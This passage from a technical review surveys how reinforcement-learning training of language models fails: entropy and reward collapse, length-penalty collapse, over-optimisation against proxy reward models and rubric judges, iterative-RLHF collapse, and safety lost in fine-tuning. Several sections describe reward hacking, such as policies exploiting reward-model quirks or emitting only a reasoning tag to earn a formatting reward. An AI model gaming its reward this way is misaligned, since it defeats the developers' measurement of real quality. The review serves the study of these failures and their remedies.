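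Responses with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise. Wu and colleagues attribute this to using the group's mean reward as the baseline, and they use a quantile instead. When rewards are 1 or 0 and the quantile is set at 0.4, the baseline is 0 for prompts that the policy solves at most 60% of the time and 1 for easier ones. If two of eight responses are correct, those two get positive advantages and the six wrong ones get zero, whereas GRPO would give all six negative advantages. If seven of eight are correct, the wrong response gets a negative advantage and the other seven get zero. With a well-chosen quantile, about 80% of responses have no effect on the update, entropy stays in a middle range, and accuracy keeps rising past the earlier plateau.

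### Collapse under a length penalty

A change in the reward itself can also bring a run down. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer, so developers add a term for length to the reward. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested several such terms on Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. In their main comparison the reward was

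$$r=c+0.3\,c\,(1-\ell/L)-\beta\,(1-c)(1-\ell/L),$$

plus a fixed amount for correct formatting. Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $L$ is the limit of 8,192. The second term is a bonus for short correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of length in wrong ones.

Under their definition, reward collapse has occurred when a run's average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The definition doesn't include the reward itself. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens in a whole response.

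| Step | β = 0, one run | β = 0, another run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0 / 3,937 | 80.6 / 1,634 | 76.0 / 1,598 | 83.8 / 1,823 | 87.6 / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
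| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

Every run with $\beta$ above zero collapsed, as did one of the two runs with $\beta=0$. YSS and colleagues' definition would probably not cover these cases. If the MATH-500 figures are a fair guide to the training problems, the average reward in the $\beta=0.05$ run, excluding the formatting reward, fell from about 0.97 to 0.76. The drop was only about a fifth, over more than a thousand steps, because the bonus for brevity offset much of the reward lost from wrong answers.

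Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to how GRPO normalises rewards. They argue that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, a length penalty on the wrong ones weakly but constantly pushes the model to write less. When every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the advantages extremely large.

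The advantages can't explode, however. In a group of two they are always 1 and −1, as the paper's proof setting implies, and in a group of 16 none can exceed 3.9. When all 16 answers are wrong, the division cancels $\beta$, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.10. This would explain why the smallest penalty did as much damage as the largest.

A harder problem is that the explanation assumes wrong answers lose more reward as they get longer, but under the formula for these runs they lose less. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses $0.88\beta$, and one of 8,192 tokens loses nothing. If the runs used the formula as printed, the pressure to write less must have come from the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared. GRPO magnifies that bonus in the same way. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 44% of groups,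 and in those groups training makes the longer answers less likely, even if they are longer by only a few tokens. Lee and colleagues explain the collapse at $\beta=0$ similarly.

Collapse in three of three runs, compared with one of two, is weak evidence that the penalty on wrong answers matters. Stronger evidence comes from a wider comparison, in which all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one in six of those that had no such term or used a simple cut-off. The eight include a plain penalty of $0.3\,\ell/L$ on every response, which does penalize long wrong answers. Training with that penalty ended at 68.0% accuracy and an average response length of 561 tokens.

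The proposed remedy, ACOER, gives the length bonus only to correct answers and adjusts it during training. It measures length against 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a floor of 512 tokens, so the reference length falls as the policy's answers get shorter. The bonus weight starts at 0.02, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens per response, 62% fewer than at the start. Its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results don't yet establish that the adjustments prevent collapse, because they come from a single training run and a fixed correct-only bonus also worked in one run before failing in another.

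### When every response earns the same reward

Lee and colleagues also found that the spread of rewards can give an early warning of collapse. In stable runs, the rewards were all identical in fewer than 35% of groups. In runs that later collapsed, that share passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

When every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the reward variance for a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a prompt solved half the time, about 0.05 for one solved 95% of the time, and zero for one always or never solved. A loss of variance can therefore mean that the policy has mastered its training problems, that they are far too hard for it, or that it has settled on one way of answering. The average reward is high in the first case and low in the second.

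The policy can still change when all advantages are zero, because many training objectives also contain a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which act on every response whatever its reward. *RAGEN-2* measures this effect in language-model agents, which take a series of actions and observe the result of each. The researchers sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and computed the two parts of the gradient separately. The part from rewards grew with the variance, which is expected because it can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. The part from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six groups. For the prompts with the least variance, most of the update therefore came from these terms rather than from the task.

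According to *RAGEN-2*, these updates gradually make the policy's reasoning more similar across prompts. The paper calls the end state template collapse. The policy still words its reasoning in many ways, so its entropy looks healthy, but the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt. To detect this, the researchers compute the probability the policy assigns to a piece of reasoning under each prompt in a batch. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the prompt will be most probable under its own prompt only 1.6% of the time. A continuous version of this measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

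The simplest remedy is to leave out prompts that provide no training signal. DAPO keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total. If four prompts have variances of 0.25, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, a share of 90% keeps the first two. This filter improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and writing code. It can't help when no prompt has any variance left, and it directs training away from problems the policy has never solved.

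### The Echo Trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind *RAGEN-2*, describes how an agent's own learning can remove the variation in its rewards. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on a gambling choice between two options, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, and an online shop. On the gambling task, the models at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might imply. Later they repeated a few fixed phrases, and their reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. When a phrase happens to precede a reward, training makes that phrase more likely, so the next batch contains more of it, and the responses and their rewards become more alike.

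The spread of rewards often narrowed well before the average fell. With PPO on the frozen lake task, the spread dropped at step 40 and the average at step 90. On the gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while the average kept rising until step 120. On Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so the spread provided no early warning. Spikes in the size of the gradient came last, and the runs seldom recovered after them. On the frozen lake task, the policy was performing close to its best when the spread dropped, so an observer couldn't then have told the approaching collapse from success.

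Entropy was a less consistent sign. Wang and colleagues list a drop in entropy as one sign of the Echo Trap, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) repeats this. But in the GRPO runs on Sokoban and the gambling task, entropy rose quickly or moved erratically as reasoning broke down. These runs look more like those YSS and colleagues studied.

To prevent collapse, the group again began by selecting prompts. Keeping the 75% with the widest spread of rewards delayed PPO's collapse on the frozen lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. This selection helped GRPO less. PPO estimates its baseline with a separate network, which delayed collapse in the gambling task and Sokoban. However, PPO did worse than GRPO on the frozen lake, where chance makes future rewards hard to predict. Removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit, as in DAPO, also lengthened the stable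 phase. No remedy was needed for the online shop task because the model was fairly good at it from the start.

*Deep Research* reports that the developers of a method called SimpleTIR found that rewards in multi-turn training can also fall because "void turns", in which the model produces neither a usable action nor an answer, corrupt the training signal. They stabilised training by discarding every attempt that contained a void turn.

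Repetitive training data can have a similar effect even when the policy's own writing is varied. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model to predict what a terminal, website or other environment will return after an agent's action. A recorded session of 13 turns can supply 13 training examples, each requiring the model to predict the next observation from everything before it, so the thirteenth example contains nearly all of the twelfth. Training on all the turns quickly led to collapse, and using one randomly chosen turn from each session solved the problem. The team calls this failure "reward collapse" and relates it to the Echo Trap, but the likeness is partial because the repetition came from the prompts, not from a habit the agent had fallen into.

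### "Policy collapse" in deep reinforcement learning

The phrase "policy collapse" has also been used outside language models, in research on small networks that learn from scratch to play games or control simulated robots. In 2023, Dohare and colleagues used it to describe how performance under PPO can rise and then fall again if training runs for longer than usual.

They traced the problem to Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. If a large gradient arrives after a long quiet period, the numerator grows much faster than the denominator, and the step is about three times as large as it would be under a steady gradient. Setting both rates to 0.99 cuts the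 step to a tenth of the steady size. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) addresses the same weakness by restarting the optimiser's step count whenever the training objective changes, which improved results on Atari games and on Craftax, a survival game.

Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the collapse with simulated robots and two-layer networks with 64 units per layer. As training went on, the KL divergence between the policy before and after each round of updates grew, even though PPO's clipping is meant to keep the two close. When they limited every weight to a fixed multiple of its initial range, the divergence stayed small and performance kept improving, on average over 30 runs. They show results only for the robots on which ordinary PPO collapses.

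*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) examines why clipping fails. Performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four robot tasks, and it collapsed sooner when PPO made more passes over each batch. In the collapsed policies, most units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the output no longer depended on the input. Entropy was high, but the policy gave the same near-uniform choice of actions in every situation. Template collapse in *RAGEN-2* is similar in this respect, and measuring entropy alone doesn't reveal either. Clipping fails because, once the network represents most situations in nearly the same way, an update for one also changes the policy in the others, including those where clipping has set the gradient to zero. By then the network has also lost much of its ability to learn, so the collapse is permanent. Penalising large changes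 in the network's internal features made the collapse less severe.

Even in this field, "policy collapse" has no fixed meaning. Shahid's *The Agency Circuit* uses it for an agent that stops acting after a series of bad outcomes. Some disappointing long runs also level off rather than fall. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of these plateaus to estimates of the loss that become poor guides to the true objective.

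### How much of this applies to language models

Changing the policy too much from one update to the next is also a problem when training language models. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with images, without a KL penalty towards the starting model. Training collapsed partway through with GRPO and with two related algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++.

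Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, fails to limit some updates when the advantage is negative. The objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, with and without clipping the ratio, and uses the smaller product. If the ratio is 5, the upper limit is 1.2 and the advantage is −1, the products are −5 and −1.2, so the objective uses −5 and clipping has no effect. The gradient is five times as strong as it would be at a ratio of 1, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Capping the ratio at 3 for negative advantages kept GRPO stable, and so did penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new policies, the same quantity that grew in Elsayed and colleagues' robot experiments. These results fit the evidence that negative advantages increase entropy, but none of these studies shows that the two effects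 cause the same collapses.

Their penalty differs from the one that Wang and colleagues removed with good results. It limits only how far the policy moves in one round, while the removed penalty ties the policy to the model it started from, no matter how many rounds have passed.

Adam's unequal settings are also used in work on language models. Lee and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.999, for example. It is unclear whether these settings contribute to collapse there, because none of these language-model studies varies them. Dead units are less likely to contribute. Moalla and colleagues' networks started from random weights, had no normalisation layers, and had to keep adapting as the agent reached new parts of a game. A language model has normalisation layers and starts with features learned from a large amount of text, and its rewards can collapse within a few hundred steps.

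Controlling the ratio doesn't guarantee a useful policy either. Liu and colleagues also tried a plain policy-gradient method that leaves the ratio out of the loss. Without clipping, it trained smoothly, but its responses shrank until some contained only the tag that opens the model's reasoning, which was enough to earn the reward for correct formatting.

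## Policies that score higher while getting worse

Over-optimisation doesn't show up in the training log, unlike a reward that falls or stops varying. The policy's responses improve for a while and then get worse, but their scores from the reward model keep rising throughout. Lambert traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that any pattern observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In RLHF, the pattern is the link between a response's score and its quality, and the pressure comes from training the policy to raise the score.

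### Why maximising an imperfect score selects its errors

Suppose each response's score is its true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response that scores $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

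If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. So choosing high scores selects for error as well as quality. But expected quality still rises with the score, so with this kind of noise a policy improves less than its score does but doesn't get worse.

Quality falls only if the errors are large on the responses that training comes to favour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible responses. The starting policy gives the first two a probability of 49% each and the third 2%. The responses' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives true quality a weight of 60% and an irrelevant feature a weight of 40%. If this feature is 1 in the third response and 0 in the others, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The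 best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
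| 0.05 | 75%, 2%, 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The proxy correctly ranks 92% of the pairs of different responses from the starting policy, because the bad response is too rare to affect the figure much. As the penalty weakens, training first moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one, then from the good one to the bad one. The proxy reward rises at both stages, so it can't show where the second begins.

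*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such errors as decision-dependent. Training changes which responses the policy writes, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. The reward model's accuracy on the old responses is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Gao and colleagues consider a case where longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

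Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true reward makes the scores wrong but preserves the ranking of responses, so the highest-scoring response is still the best one. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. Song and colleagues study another source of error, identical score distributions for every prompt, which doesn't by itself make a policy worse.

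### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Measuring this decline requires judging the quality of thousands of responses at many stages of optimisation, which is expensive to do with people. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

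They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, with no further training. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 3.6 nats for $n=100$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold score, measured from its starting value, follows

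$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients that differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero for best-of-$n$ gives a maximum score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the same step gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the score is $\beta$ times that distance.

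The table shows both curves with illustrative coefficients: $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-$n$ | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 200 | – | 0.99 |
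| 400 | – | 0.02 |

Best-of-$n$ peaks here at about 147 samples and would lose its whole gain at 24 million. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same effect, as it did in the experiments, so the same KL value doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

The curves show averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored higher than the sponge on both measures.

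Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve them. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

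Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes. It even occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact equation.

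This can also happen without a trained reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions, with a cheap language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

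The stronger judge may be wrong too, but a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it wouldn't explain why that curve fell while the other rose.

To make the criteria harder to exploit, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of them from the reward at each step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. With half removed, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% on science between steps 400 and 600, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were used. On medicine, it averaged 30.1%, compared with 28.2%. Its peak scores rose less, from 67.5% to 69.8% on science and from 31.2% to 31.5% on medicine. The method mostly slows the decline, so it helps less if a developer can find the peak and stop training there.

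Gao and colleagues had no clear law for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating optimisation as a choice among independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and always picking it costs about $\log N$ nats of KL divergence. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about the rest. The gain in true reward therefore can't exceed

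$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful KL budget only from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, and the largest possible gain by 37%.

The experiments covered that range of $M$, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The results therefore support diminishing returns much more clearly than they support the square root over $\log M$, although the evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

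The theorem explains why quality stops rising but not why it then falls. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising that estimate harder never lowers expected quality. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one, so the KL budgets may not carry over to PPO or GRPO.

### A gradual decline with an abrupt name

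Goodhart used "collapse" to mean the breakdown of a statistical relationship. Papers on RLHF more often use it to describe how bad the policy has become by the end of training. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses "performance collapse" to describe the gold score dropping below zero at a KL divergence beyond about 200.

The decline is usually smooth. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting value when $d$ is $e$ (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, it would return to its starting value around step 2,700. Yang and colleagues' science run, the steeper of their two, lost an average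 of under 3 points per 50 steps. YSS and colleagues' criterion for reward collapse, a halving within 50 steps, wouldn't detect even a faster decline of this kind, because it applies to the training reward, which was still rising.

A gradual decline can look sudden to a developer who tests the policy only at the end of training. Some declines may actually be sudden. Gao and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' finding of sharp transitions in other reinforcement-learning environments. They also warn that their own curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

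### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty stopped the policy at an earlier point on that curve. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. In either case, developers have to choose the penalty's weight without knowing where quality will peak.

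A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that quality is intact. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007. If that is an average per token, as is common in training logs, a 300-token answer would have a total of about 2 nats, which is still low for PPO. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

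Early stopping on held-out judgements measures quality directly, so it doesn't require guessing a safe KL divergence. The judgements must come from a source that didn't supply the reward. In a 2022 experiment described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the other. This check needs no new human preferences, but two reward models trained on similar data may share errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error will score well on both.

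A stronger judge, like the one Yang and colleagues used, shares fewer errors with the reward model but costs more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends human judgements, together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. With any of these methods, developers recognise the peak in the policy's quality only after training has passed it, so they need saved copies of the policy to return to. Stopping early does not correct the reward model's errors, so it limits how far the policy can improve.

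### Fresh preferences and several reward models

Developers can instead correct the errors as the policy reaches them. In iterative RLHF, they collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$, assuming that the coefficients in their formula stay the same in every round and the distances add up. With the illustrative $\beta$ of 0.2 and $d=10$, the second round adds 1.39, the third 0.81 and the fourth 0.58.

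Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with small models: a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million, and a gold model of 7 billion in place of human labelers. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, and the gains faded after about the third. The results depended heavily on what the researchers carried over between rounds. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time was the most reliable choice, though it discards what the policy learned in the previous round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it failed to recover from over-optimisation in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

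An ensemble uses several reward models, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. If three models score a response 9, 3 and 4, the average is 5.3 and the minimum is 3, so exploiting the first model's error brings a much smaller reward. The policy can still exploit errors that all the members share. Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging them was no better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum gave results close to those from pooling all the preferences. Every member has to score the policy's responses during training, so the computation required grows with the size of the ensemble.

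### "Alignment collapse" in iterative RLHF

Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses also lets the policy influence its future reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ordinary training ignores this influence and can fail as a result. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and those responses then make up most of the new training data. By the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the result, in which repeated rounds of training settle on low-quality responses with high scores instead of approaching what people want.

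They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and retraining gives it the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the data the policy has generated. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, the full effect of changing the policy is

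$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

PPO and similar algorithms follow only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the steering term, is the effect of the policy's responses on the reward they will earn once the reward model is retrained.

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), puts the steering term back. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by how much training on a response would change that response's own score. If $U$ is the response's true quality, the correction to its reward $r$ is

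$$-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength and the last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. Take a response that scores 5 but is worth 3, with a last factor of 4 and $\gamma=0.1$. The correction is −0.8, which reduces its reward to 4.2. It now loses to a response that scores 4.5 and is worth 4.5.

The approximation saves computation and also changes which responses the term favours. The exact term favours any response that will raise future rewards, whether or not those rewards are accurate, whereas the approximate term always penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones.

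Developers don't know $U$, so the "lookahead" version estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the score was probably too high. In the language-model experiment below, this estimate had the right sign in 93% of cases.

Gauthier and colleagues demonstrate the collapse itself only in small simulations where the true quality is known. In one, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, but with FPO it reached that point. Without FPO, enlarging the layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse, and keeping all past data also let the policy approach the best point. The benefit of keeping old data agrees with Wolf and colleagues' results.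 Together, these findings suggest that alignment collapse is more a risk of reward models that are weak or trained only on recent data than of iteration itself.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt, and training made it imitate the one with the highest reward, with or without the FPO correction. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences used to retrain the reward model. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

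| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with known preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with known preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first version uses the frozen model's preferences to choose among responses, an advantage developers wouldn't have. Those preferences come from the probability the frozen model assigns to each response, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its result is modest. The paper reports a one-sided $p$-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the runs used a single random seed. None of the three comparisons includes the untrained Llama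 model, so they show that FPO can improve on standard training but not that standard training had collapsed.

### The same label for safety lost in fine-tuning

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term for a different problem. Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless material, such as mathematics exercises, can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They argue that safe behaviour depends on a small number of sensitive directions among the model's parameters. Fine-tuning at first moves almost at right angles to these directions, so it appears harmless, but the curvature of the training loss gradually bends its path towards them.

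Under their assumptions, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. At exactly that rate, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. Only about 6% of the final damage is present at the halfway point, so damage that builds up smoothly can look like a sudden failure.

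Their experiments on two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters support parts of this account, though they don't test the fourth power. The sensitive directions were indeed few. When fine-tuning updated all the parameters, datasets that made the model more harmful generally produced updates that overlapped more with those directions. The relationship was unclear for LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. This kind of alignment collapse can happen without a reward model, so collecting new preferences to correct a reward model wouldn't prevent it.

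## Policies that lose variety

A policy can also lose variety while its answers stay good. For example, if it is asked for ten stories about a doctor, it may write competent stories that all have the same main character. The average reward doesn't reveal this, because the reward model scores each response on its own.

Mode collapse means that the policy gives only a few of the distinct good responses it could give. Entropy collapse means that its next-token distributions sharpen. Either can happen without the other, because most tokens in a long response have little to do with which answer the response gives.

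### Token entropy and distinct answers

Token entropy doesn't measure how many different kinds of solution a policy produces. A policy that averages 0.02 nats per token has 20 nats of entropy over 1,000 tokens, as much as an even choice among about 485 million responses. An even choice between an algebraic and a geometric proof takes only 0.69 nats, so a policy can keep both proofs with a token entropy close to zero. A policy that always gives the algebraic proof can still have 69 nats of entropy if it words each of the proof's 50 steps in one of four equally likely ways.

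To count the proofs and not the wordings, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* sorts a policy's correct and soundly reasoned responses into modes, where responses with the same core strategy share a mode. If $Z$ is the mode of a response, the effective number of modes for a prompt $x$ is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(x)=\exp\big(H(Z \mid \text{correct and sound},\,x)\big).$$

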